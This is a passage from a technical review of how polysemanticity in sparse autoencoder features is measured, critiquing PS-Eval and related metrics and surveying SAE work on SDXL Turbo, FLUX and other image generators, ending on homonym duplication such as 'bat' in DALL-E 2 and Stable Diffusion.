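Arora and colleagues then recovered the senses by sparse coding, the problem that an SAE also addresses. They used about 2,000 directions, which they call atoms, and allowed each word at most five. The atoms for "tie" correspond roughly to clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singer atom is a mistake, and they note that the last one or two atoms for a word are often wrong.

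This supports PS-Eval less strongly than it seems to, because GPT-2 has a fixed vector for each word only at its input. At the second "space" in PS-Eval's template, the model has already processed the whole sentence, and the activation may represent only the intended sense. In that case, the SAE has no mixture of senses to separate, and PS-Eval only checks whether two activations, each with one sense, lead to different top features.

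A word's vector can be a sum of senses even when no neuron is mixed. Suppose a network has one neuron for outer space and another for gaps, and the word "space" on its own sets them to 0.3 and 0.7. The word's vector is then a weighted sum of two senses, as Arora and colleagues describe, but both neurons are monosemantic.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that an SAE would mix the senses of a word in particular. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse a simplified setting in which the SAE has fewer features than there are concepts. Take three concepts $i$, $j$ and $k$ and an SAE with two features, one of them for $k$. Using the other for $i$ and $j$ jointly gives a lower reconstruction error than using it for $j$ alone exactly when

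$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ and $j$ are present and $k$ is not, and so on. In words, $j$ has to occur with $i$ more often than without it. A single use of "space" almost never means both outer space and a gap, so an SAE would gain nothing by merging those two. But the word "space" and one of its senses do occur together, and merging them could pay.

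Such a merger would make PS-Eval's score misleading. Mencattini and colleagues define the polysemanticity of an SAE as the average over its features of

$$1 - \max_{\ell} \cos^2(\hat{v}, v_\ell),$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction and $v_\ell$ the direction of concept $\ell$. Suppose one feature lies halfway between "the word space" and "outer space", and another halfway between "the word space" and "gap". With concept directions at right angles, each has a polysemanticity of $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. Yet the top feature would follow the meaning perfectly.

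### A feature for the word itself

PS-Eval can also make the opposite error and penalize a monosemantic feature. For example, a feature that fires on the word "space" whatever it means is monosemantic, since it responds to one thing, a particular word. But if it is the most active feature in both sentences of a different-sense pair, PS-Eval marks the pair as wrong. An SAE whose top features were all of this kind would score 0.5 on accuracy.

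Some evidence suggests that the current word dominates many SAE features. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the features in a layer 8 SAE from Joseph Bloom's series for GPT-2 small could activate on a single token without context. The paper also compared activations at the ends of 38,000 prompts with those for single tokens. The prompt's last token on its own often gave nearly the closest match, so the rest of the prompt had changed the activation's direction relatively little. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) attributes the problem to training SAEs to reproduce the model's state at each token separately, which favours surface-level features over broader meaning.

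Features that respond to only one word seem to be much rarer at the relevant depth. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that 91% of the features in GPT-2 small that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants are in layer 0. This is compatible with the 76% figure, because a feature that a lone token can activate may also respond to many other tokens.

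Still, wording continues to influence representations beyond the early layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the representation of the first sentence was sometimes closer to that of the similarly worded sentence than to that of the paraphrase. This happened less often in deeper layers but never disappeared. These were representations of whole sentences, so the result is only indirect evidence about the activation at one word.

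PS-Eval's template may add to the problem by repeating the target word. A feature for repeated words could therefore fire strongly in both texts.

Minegishi and colleagues do not discuss features for the word itself. They defend the link between features and senses with logit-lens examples, and conclude from them that a monosemantic feature "can correspond to a specific word meaning". The "space" example supports that conclusion, but PS-Eval depends on the stronger claim that a good SAE *must* have such features.

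In the work on word vectors, "tie" shares a single clothing atom with "trousers" and "blouse" rather than having its own atom for that sense. Arora and colleagues point out that 2,000 atoms are too coarse to represent individual dictionary senses, so they identify a word's senses using both the atom and the word's own vector. An SAE could similarly represent a sense with one feature for the word and another for the topic, which would be hard to call a failure.

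### When the sense is not in the top feature

Suppose the feature for the word "space" has strength 5 in both sentences, while a feature for outer space has strength 3 in one and a feature for gaps has strength 3 in the other. The full set of active features distinguishes the two senses, but PS-Eval counts an error because the top feature is the same in both sentences.

Comparing all the features, as Minegishi and colleagues suggest, works in this example. The cosine similarity between the two sentences is

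$$\frac{5 \times 5}{5^2 + 3^2} = \frac{25}{34} \approx 0.74,$$

while two sentences with the same sense and the same strengths have a similarity of 1. Real sentences would also activate features for teeth, jungles and so on, so someone would have to tune a threshold on separate data.

The larger problem is that cosine similarity can't detect mixing. If we rotate all the feature vectors in the same way, every cosine stays the same, even though each entry is now a mixture of the old ones. A test based on similarity can therefore show that the features jointly contain information about the sense, but not that any single feature isolates it. A better fix might be to pick, for each word, the feature that best separates its senses in some sentences, then test it on others. This would still test individual features while allowing the useful one to rank second, but it would need many more sentences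 per word than PS-Eval has.

### Has the model separated the senses?

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured how far apart GPT-2 small's activations are for the same word in two sentences that give it unrelated meanings. They also inserted the activation from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the sentence the activation came from.

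| Layers of GPT-2 small | Mean cosine distance | Matching next tokens after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.069 | 34% |
| 4–8 | 0.215 | 77–79% |
| 9–11 | 0.167 | 96–97% |

The 34% probably means the early swaps did almost nothing, since Scott and colleagues chose pairs whose predictions already overlapped by up to 40%. The figure for the last layers is high almost automatically, because few layers remain that could change the result. The middle row is more informative, as it shows that by the middle layers much of what distinguishes the two contexts is present at the word itself.

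PS-Eval numbers GPT-2's layers from 1 to 12 and Scott and colleagues number them from 0 to 11, so PS-Eval's default layer 4 is on the border between the first two groups. The model may well have separated some senses there and not others. An above-chance PS-Eval score shows that it has separated some, but when a pair fails, we can't tell from the score whether the failure comes from the model or the SAE.

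There are two reasons for some caution about the distances. In one of the example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", so GPT-2 cannot use it when processing "bank". Scott and colleagues also have no GPT-2 comparison between two different sentences that use a word in the same sense, so part of the distance may come from differences in topic or grammar.

Layer depth also affects comparisons between models. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that, on the Word-in-Context task, information about word meaning in Llama-2 peaks around layers 6–8 of 32. Scott and colleagues found that the distance between senses falls again in the late layers of all three models they tested, though the distinction still affects the output. PS-Eval's SAE for Gemma2-2B comes from layer 20 of 26, so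 its near-chance score could partly reflect its depth.

Minegishi and colleagues say that one should assume, in principle, that a language model's performance is independent of its SAE's, and they leave the relation to future work. But their conclusions require more than this assumption, because they attribute score differences to the SAEs when comparing activation functions and to the language model when comparing layers. Comparing activation functions is safer because all the SAEs receive the same activations. Judging an SAE in absolute terms would still require the missing baseline from the raw activations.

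### Measuring mixed neurons directly

Other researchers have tried to measure polysemanticity without polysemous words. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start from texts with labels, such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business or science. For each neuron or SAE feature, they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of its activations on texts with label $i$. With $k$ labels, the separability score is

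$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the neuron's activations look the same for every label and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. Averaged over all neurons or features, the results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia categories | Named entities |
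|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The SAEs do better on every dataset, and the larger SAE does best. When Fereidouni and colleagues partly suppressed activations to remove one concept, higher separability correlated with more selective removal ($r = 0.771$). This correlation pools the SAEs with the original models, so it may partly reflect the difference between those two groups.

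Separability may not mean monosemanticity. A neuron that fires at around 10 for sports, 20 for business, 30 for science and 40 for world news would score 1, although it responds to all four. A feature for commas would score close to 0 if commas were equally common in all four topics, although it is monosemantic. The feature for the word "space" raises the same problem.

A special rule also gives a neuron a score of 1 if it is active for only one label. This is reasonable because an ideal feature for sports would score only $\sqrt{0.811/2} \approx 0.64$ if zeros counted as ordinary activations. But a feature that fires once in the whole dataset also scores 1, which is far more likely to happen in a sparse SAE than among the model's own neurons. Some of the SAEs' advantage could therefore come from this rule.

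For vision, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, start from the neuron instead of from labels. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier, and found the 50 image patches that most strongly activate each neuron. They then used CLIP to embed the patches and sorted them into two to five clusters. The index is a product of three scores:

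$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}.$$

$\hat{S}$ measures how distinct the clusters are, $\hat{Q}$ measures how well they match the images' class labels, and $\hat{D}$ measures how clearly CLIP can match each cluster to one text description. Gupta and Kumar compare each raw score with its values on randomised data and rescale it so that 0.5 means chance, so the product's chance level is $0.5^3 = 0.125$. A high product means the neuron is polysemantic.

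A randomly chosen real neuron scored higher than a randomised one 98.7% of the time in layer4, the stage near the network's output, and 94.0% of the time in the earlier layer3. Layer4 neurons also had higher scores overall. One of them, for example, responded to column-like structures and foliage in a split of about 54 to 46.

The randomisation for $\hat{S}$ cannot work as the paper describes it. Gupta and Kumar apply random rotations to the embeddings, but rotations preserve the distances between patches, so the clusters stay intact. Every neuron should get an $\hat{S}$ of about 0.5. Yet they report that $\hat{S}$ alone perfectly separates real from randomised neurons in layer4, so the code presumably does something else.

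The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gives a ranking that correlates with the original at only about 0.42, and changing the text encoder gives values of $\hat{D}$ that correlate at about 0.21.

In a further experiment on ten high-scoring neurons, Gupta and Kumar replaced the most activating patch in an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly. They take this as support for the clusters. However, the drop fits poorly with the claim that these neurons respond to both clusters, because patches from both were among the 50 that activated the neuron most strongly.

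The three tests define a mixed neuron or feature differently, and each could misjudge a monosemantic one:

| Test | Evidence of mixing | A monosemantic feature it could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| PS-Eval | Same top feature for two senses of a word | A feature for the word "space" |
| Separability score | Similar activations for different labels | A feature for commas |
| Polysemanticity Index | Strongest patches form distinct, nameable clusters | A feature for fur, if its patches cluster by animal |

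Mencattini and colleagues propose a way to check such measures when the true concepts are unknown. In their theory, the lowest achievable polysemanticity never rises when an SAE is allowed more active features or more reconstruction error. They tested nine metrics from the SAEBench suite on SAEs for Gemma, and none clearly followed this pattern. The metric that uses a language model to judge explanations of features moved opposite to the prediction in 89% of the relevant comparisons between TopK SAEs. The check is not conclusive, because the theory describes the best possible SAE at each setting and any particular SAE may fall short of that. Mencattini and colleagues suggest building metrics on data with controlled meanings. PS-Eval's labeled pairs are data of this kind, but they did not check PS-Eval.

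### What a polysemy test can show

A PS-Eval accuracy well above 0.5 shows that the model's activations contain information related to word sense and that the SAE's top features capture some of it, though topic may account for part of this. If the language model and layer are held fixed, the score can also show which of two SAEs captures this information in its top features more often.

A high score on PS-Eval cannot show that the features are monosemantic. Suppose the top feature for "space" in a sentence about astronauts also fires on recipes for onion soup. PS-Eval measures that feature only at the word "space", so the pair would still count as correct. A low score is even harder to interpret, because the SAE may have a clean feature for the word regardless of its sense, a lower-ranked feature may represent the sense, or the model may not have separated the senses.

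A test for mixed features would have to check what else activates each top feature in a large and varied collection of text beyond the sentence pairs. The polysemous words would select the features to examine, and the evidence about mixing would come from the other text.

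## Sparse autoencoders in Stable Diffusion and later image generators

Researchers have applied SAEs to several parts of image generators, including the text encoder and various layers of the denoiser. The most detailed evidence comes from the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained on the denoiser of SDXL Turbo. Minegishi and colleagues considered using these SAEs with ambiguous prompts.

### Training on SDXL Turbo

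The denoiser in SDXL Turbo is a U-net, a network that shrinks the image's grid in stages and then enlarges it. Eleven of its blocks contain cross-attention, which feeds the prompt into the network. Surkov and colleagues switched off one block at a time, looked at the resulting images for five prompts, and kept the four blocks that seemed to matter most. These are down.2.1 on the shrinking side, mid.0 at the narrowest point, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 on the enlarging side.

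Each block adds an update to the signal passing through it. At grid location $(i,j)$, the SAE's input is that update alone:

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D_{ij}^{\text{out}} - D_{ij}^{\text{in}}.$$

This isolates the block's own contribution, whereas $D^{\text{out}}$ would also include everything that earlier blocks had added. It doesn't isolate the effect of a single location or word, because each block has several layers of attention to the prompt and to the rest of the image, and the update at one location can depend on all of these.

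The team collected training data by running SDXL Turbo in its one-step mode on 1.5 million LAION-COCO captions. The grid at these blocks is 16×16, so each block produces 256 vectors per caption, or 384 million across all captions. Each location covers 32×32 pixels of a 512×512 image. Each block has its own SAE, which processes every location in the same way.

The vectors have 1,280 dimensions and the SAEs have 5,120 features, an expansion factor of 4, compared with PS-Eval's default of 32. The SAEs use TopK, which keeps $k$ features active per location. At $k=10$, the reconstruction captured 74% of the variance of the updates in down.2.1, but only 59% in mid.0. More features or a higher $k$ improved the reconstruction, and the main experiments use $k=160$. But many of the published examples of individual features come from the $k=10$ SAEs, so the evidence that features have clear meanings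 comes partly from different SAEs than the evidence that editing them is useful.

### Switching on a feature in one region

Replacing a block's update with the SAE's reconstruction changes the image slightly. To keep this error out of their experiments, Surkov and colleagues leave the original update in place and add a feature's direction $\mathbf{f}_\rho$ to it:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \alpha M_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_\rho.$$

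The mask $M$ is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the feature. For example, adding a feature for tiger stripes over a cat's face gives it a tiger's markings.

The full SDXL model needs an extra trick because it uses classifier-free guidance. At each step, it runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

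$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose a feature shifts a prediction by $\delta$. Adding the feature to both runs shifts the result by only $\delta$, because the difference between the runs stays the same. Adding it only to the run with the prompt gives $w\delta$, and also subtracting it from the other run gives $(2w-1)\delta$. With $w = 7.5$, a common setting, the three shifts are $\delta$, $7.5\delta$ and $14\delta$. This is a linear approximation, but it fits the results of Surkov and colleagues, in which the stripes were invisible with the first method and the third method worked best.

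### What the four blocks specialise in

One of their test prompts describes a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a barbecue party. In down.2.1, the most active features included ones for the sloth, the suit and the party decorations, and subtracting them removed or changed those things. In up.0.1, the top features concerned light, shadow, colour and fur texture. The features in up.0.0 add small details such as buttons and collars, and seem to work only where the surrounding image suits them. Edits in mid.0 had subtle effects that the team found hard to describe.

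Surkov and colleagues suggest that down.2.1 sets the composition, up.0.0 adds detail, and up.0.1 fills in colour and texture. SDXL Turbo seems to go through these stages in a single pass, whereas other diffusion models follow a similar order over many denoising steps.

Measurements of locality support part of this. Strongly suppressing features in up.0.1 changed pixels by an average of 125 (out of a possible 765) in one region and 27 in the other. For down.2.1, the averages were 148 and 116. According to the table's caption, the larger changes are outside the active region. The main text places them inside, which is probably right, because a feature for fur should mostly change the fur.

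### Whether the features mean one thing

To measure how specific a feature is, the team took ten images from the 5% that activated it most and averaged the CLIP similarity of every pair:

| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images score 0.57, and images from the same prompt score 0.89. The SAE features are more specific than neurons in every block, but only slightly in mid.0.

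This score can't rule out polysemantic features. Suppose a feature fires for two unrelated prompts, and the sample has five images from each. Of the 45 pairs, 20 share a prompt and 25 do not, so the feature scores

$$\frac{20 \times 0.89 + 25 \times 0.57}{45} \approx 0.71,$$

which is above the average for mid.0 and not far below the other three. The score can also be unfair to a monosemantic feature. A feature for stripes might fire on tigers, sofas and shirts, and CLIP compares whole images, so these would look dissimilar.

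For down.2.1, GPT-4o captioned each feature after seeing images that activated it. Many captions are precise, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", but others are vague, such as one about "containment or organized enclosure". Surkov and colleagues then found the 100 prompts closest to each caption and generated images from them. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% for the random baseline. The captions therefore predict feature activity, but features also fail to activate in many images where their captions suggest they should. Some of these failures may come from bad captions or from SDXL Turbo ignoring part of a prompt.

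A near-random sample of features, the first six and last six in each block, is also less tidy than the hand-picked examples. One up.0.0 feature fired strongly for prompts about the sun over Saturn, a football player throwing a ball and a light-up Hyundai logo. The prompts alone don't show whether this feature mixes unrelated concepts or consistently represents round or glowing shapes.

### RIEBench

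RIEBench, the benchmark that Surkov and colleagues built, tests features by moving them from one image to another. It has nine kinds of edit, such as changing an object, a colour or the background. Each case has two prompts that differ in one visual aspect, for example "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate both images from the same starting noise.
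2. Use a segmentation model to find the bunny in one image and the pig in the other.
3. Average each feature's activation over each animal, and rank the features by

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}.$$

4. Generate the bunny image again, adding the features with the highest values and subtracting those with the lowest.

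A feature for snouts might make up 8% of the total activation on the pig and none on the bunny, so $\gamma = 0.08$. A feature for big eyes that makes up 5% of the activation on both has $\gamma = 0$ and is not used in the edit. The details vary slightly with the type of edit. To delete an object, for instance, the procedure contrasts it with its background.

The edit should then raise CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original bunny image low. LPIPS measures how different two images look. These goals conflict because an edit that replaced the entire picture would do well on CLIP similarity but badly on LPIPS.

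The team looked through the first 50 examples of each kind of edit and kept those where both images showed what the prompts asked for and the segmentation worked. This left 296 pairs, between 20 and 47 per kind. They compared the SAE features with individual neurons (51,200 per block) and with activation steering, which transfers the whole update $\Delta D$ at once. They reported the results as curves, with no summary score. For a given LPIPS, the SAE features reached a higher CLIP similarity than both alternatives in eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the image.

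Steering also did well, and the SAE can't beat it by much when transferring many features. The active features add up to the update, apart from reconstruction error, so transferring all of them at normal strength amounts to steering. The SAE's advantage comes from transferring some features and leaving out the rest.

RIEBench moves features in groups of up to about 160. A successful edit shows that the group captures the difference between a pig and a bunny, but any one feature in it could still respond to unrelated concepts. For example, the edited pig would look just as good if a snout feature also responded to electrical sockets.

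Most of the features came from up.0.1 for edits to colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for other edits. Surprisingly few came from down.2.1, given its strong effects elsewhere. The counts are of the features that differed most between the two images before any transfer, so they do not measure each block's effect. The two images in a pair also share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions may not differ much.

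*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a later paper on the same SAEs, found in preliminary experiments that features from down.2.1 were better than those from other blocks at removing and inserting objects. The main experiment uses the 20 objects of the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, such as horses and sandwiches. For each object, the method looks for the smallest set of features, up to 64, that lets a linear classifier distinguish locations on the object from the background nearly as well as it can with all 5,120. It then uses this set for both removal and insertion.

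| Feature selection, with searched strength | Target object gone | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's method | 83% | 99.5% |
| SAeUron's method | 94% | 98.3% |

SAeUron, an earlier method by Cywiński and Deja, uses SAE features to make a diffusion model unlearn a concept. It picks features that are more active on the concept than on other data, then generates images with many combinations of feature count and strength to find the best combination. Baker reports that his own selection needs about 9,000 times less computation. But his 83% result also relies on a search over strengths, and with that search included, his method needs only about eight times less computation than SAeUron. When the strength was chosen without the search, the object disappeared from 68% of the images.

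When an object was inserted, the classifier's score for it changed at most 2.6 times as much as its average score for the other 19 objects. Success at both removing and inserting objects is better evidence than success at only one, because features that merely accompany an object might be enough to disrupt it but not to create it. However, the test can detect side effects only on 20 objects and 50 styles. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), another method for erasing concepts, starts from the same kind of SAE, applied to block updates.

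### Features across denoising steps

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs only on one-step images, but the SAEs also work without further training on four-step SDXL Turbo and on the full SDXL model with 20 or more steps. Reconstruction remains good throughout, and the feature vectors at neighbouring steps soon become very similar. The researchers conclude that the features are largely shared across steps.

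High similarity between neighbouring steps is weak evidence that distant steps are similar. A cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same direction would add up to a right angle. The features active at the end could therefore differ a lot from those at the start. Timing also matters for edits. Features in up.0.1 start to have an effect at later steps than those in down.2.1, and edits that start later preserve more of the original image.

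Other researchers have handled the multiple steps of diffusion in different ways. *Revelio* (2024) applies SAEs with a fixed number of active features to different models, layers and steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a separate SAE for each step to follow how concepts develop, which a one-step model cannot show. *TIDE* (2025) uses a single dictionary for all steps of a diffusion transformer, with an encoder that takes the step into account.

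The most informative comparison is in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026). They recorded the update of the cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps. An SAE could take all six activations at one location as a single long input, so that each feature describes a pattern across the six steps. But most of each activation carries over from the one before. If a bird appears at the second recorded step, it will still be there in the remaining four, and a feature for it has to cover all of them.

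Yeung and colleagues therefore fit a linear prediction of each activation $\mathbf{a}_i$ from the previous one and keep only the error:

$$\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{a}_i - (W_i\,\mathbf{a}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i).$$

The prediction accounts for about two thirds of the variance after the first recorded step. They train the SAE on the first activation and the five prediction errors. The bird now shows up mainly at the step where it first appears. In this SAE, 64% of the features have at least 60% of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the original activations.

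To test this, they took 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench and switched from one prompt to the other, such as from a cat to a tiger, at one of four points during generation. A linear classifier then had to identify the point from the change in feature activations:

| SAE input | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all steps together | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Original activations, all steps together | 0.31 | 0.33 |
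| Errors, separate SAE for each step | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Original activations, one dictionary reused at each step | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The separate SAEs do best when all features are used, partly because each feature belongs to one step, so the active features already identify the step. But they provide no way to track a feature across steps. The single dictionary reused at every step, which is closest to the approach of Surkov and colleagues, retains rather little information about timing.

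These results concern when features change. Yeung and colleagues trained only one SAE of each type, on one layer, and say that what the features mean and what they cause remain open questions. The five most informative features did not reveal what kind of edit had been made. Still, the top feature in an image generator may differ between an early and a late step even though the prompt's meaning has not changed, so top features from two images have to be compared at the same step.

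### FLUX and other diffusion transformers

Newer generators mostly replace the U-net with a transformer. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter model that can make an image in one step. They worked mainly at layer 18, about halfway through the model. Their SAEs reconstruct the running total in the residual stream instead of one block's update.

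At first, more than 99% of the features never fired. Most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies in a few dozen directions, so an SAE can achieve a low error by reconstructing only those. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

To check the features' meanings, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash describe each feature from the images that activated it most, with the active areas painted blue. They then had it judge, one image at a time, whether the description fitted. SAE features scored better than the model's neurons, although a few neurons had extremely high scores.

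It is unclear how much weight this result deserves. Shabalin and colleagues also tested a dictionary built from training-data activations that the existing dictionary reconstructed badly, and it scored about as well as the SAE. But the two looked clearly different. The SAE's features tended to be objects such as hats and faces, while the other dictionary's tended to be colours, textures and regions. The score measures how well a description fits a feature, so a colour feature described as "blue" can score as well as an object feature described as "hat". The score also relies on the strongest activations, so it could miss a second meaning that activates a feature more weakly.

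Adding a feature to the image worked only when the prompt was already related to it. A feature for anime style changed the result for "A cartoon" but not for a prompt about a person. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that a feature has been mislabeled.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two other one-step transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the SAE type and how they rescaled the activations. One TopK SAE explained 99.97% of the variance even though it used only 1.5% of its features. In most comparisons, subtracting the average activation before training increased the number of features used.

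They also tested whether single features could be used to make a specific edit, such as turning a dress red. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different image, and averaged their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. They then chose the feature whose average was closest to the embedding of the search text. Searching for "red dress" often found features for dresses, so a second version subtracted the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress". This version gave better results with every dictionary they tried.

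Across 1,000 cases, one feature chosen this way achieved on average 69–82% of the effect of an edit that uses much more information, namely the full difference between the activations for the original and the desired image. This is more direct evidence about single features than RIEBench provides. The test is somewhat generous, though, because SigLIP 2 is used both to choose the feature and to score the result, and because Xu and colleagues report the best of several strengths for each case, which would give even an irrelevant feature some gain. A redder dress also does not show that the feature is only about red. Averaging the patches could hide a feature for two unrelated things, since the average would fall somewhere between them.

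None of these experiments traces how a feature in one layer produces a feature in the next. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), this is difficult with SAEs because the connection between two features passes through a nonlinear part of the network, so researchers have to estimate it separately for every input.

### SAEs before and after the denoiser

*Concept Steerers* (2025) applies the SAE to the text encoder, before image generation begins. The SAE is trained only once, and users can then strengthen or weaken concepts such as nudity or a photographic style. Shabalin and colleagues object that features found there are less likely to be the ones the image model uses, which is a fair point if the goal is to explain how the denoiser works. The text encoder is still an obvious place to study ambiguous words, because the denoiser receives the prompt only through it. But the evidence in *Concept Steerers*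 is about control over the images, which doesn't show that each feature represents a single concept, since a concept can be easy to control through several mixed features.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, also work on the prompt's embedding, in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but decide in advance what the features will be. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes, including hair colour, pose, objects and setting. Each attribute has its own block of ten numbers, which are zero unless the prompt contains it. There is no encoder and no sparsity penalty. Training adjusts the numbers $Y$ and a decoder $W$ together to minimise

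$$\|X - W\sigma(Y)\|,$$

where $X$ holds the prompt embeddings. To change brown hair to blond, one replaces the first block of numbers with the second and decodes.

This worked in all of the more than 50 images that El Harzli and colleagues inspected, including combinations of hair, eyes and setting that were absent from the training prompts. They point out that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the image sometimes changed too. These other changes show that assigning one label to a block does not make it monosemantic. The design is also unsuited to studying how a model handles ambiguity, because an attribute has the same ten numbers in every prompt. If "crane" were on the list, its code could not change with the context. Listing the bird and the machine separately would only put the researcher's own distinction into the dictionary.

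At the other end, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, never look inside the generator. Their SAE has 32,000 features and runs on DINOv2, a separate vision model that learned from images without captions. They took 10,000 captioned photographs, had four generators make an image from each caption, and compared how active each feature was on the real and the generated images:

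$$\delta(k) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{mean activation on generated} - \text{mean activation on real}\big).$$

They call a concept suppressed if its value is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wood textures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar profiles (a correlation of 0.82), while PixArt and Kandinsky differed more from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (correlations of 0.41 and 0.46).

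A concept counts as suppressed only if $\delta$ falls below 0.1, which requires its mean activation to drop by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. By this formula, a concept with a mean activation of 1 in real photographs could vanish completely without counting as suppressed. The evidence that the features have clear meanings consists mostly of example images. With an ambiguous prompt, an SAE of this kind could help identify which sense the generator drew, but it could not show whether the denoiser had kept the senses separate while generating the image.

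## Polysemous prompts as a test of diffusion models

In the prompt "a bat on a stone floor", the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If an image generator always draws the animal, the prompt tests only one sense. If it draws both objects, features for both should be active, and PS-Eval's comparison of top features no longer has a clear right answer.

### What generators draw for "bat"

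Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, gave the prompt "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. Eleven of the 12 images showed both a flying mammal and a baseball bat. A person could read a phrase like "a flying bat" either way, they point out, but never both ways at once. They call this doubling homonym duplication, homonyms being words that share a spelling but have unrelated meanings. Across 17 prompts it occurred in 80% of the images. (The paper gives the total as 216 images, but 17 prompts with 12 images each make 204, and 204 fits the percentage.)

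The 80% figure is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs in ordinary use, because Rassin and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke it. When they gave DALL-E 2 the ambiguous words alone, only "bass" and "date" produced both senses. Most of their prompts add context that suggests the less common sense but still fits the more common one. For example, "A fan at a hot sports event" produced both supporters and cooling fans.

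The bat example also needs a control. DALL-E 2 might add a baseball bat to any picture of a baseball stadium, so it would help to test a prompt with an owl flying over the same stadium. Rassin and colleagues report that "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" gives only the animal, but that prompt drops "baseball" as well as adding "fruit", and either change could explain why the baseball bat disappears. They did run controls for a related effect, in which one word changes how the model draws another object. "A seal is opening a letter" produced a sealed letter in 10 of 12 images, compared with 1 of 12 for "a large water mammal is opening a letter".

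White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, proposed an explanation for the doubling, using Stable Diffusion. They added together the encodings of two different words and gave the sum to the denoiser, which could then draw both objects in one image. They also found that CLIP's text encoder represents a polysemous word as a mixture of its senses, much like the fixed word vectors that Arora and colleagues studied. Linear edits to this encoding influenced which sense appeared in the image. With invented weights, the encoding of "bat" might be

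$$v_{\text{bat}} \approx 0.7\,v_{\text{animal}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{club}}.$$

Adding $0.5\,(v_{\text{club}} - v_{\text{animal}})$ changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, so the generator should now favour the club.

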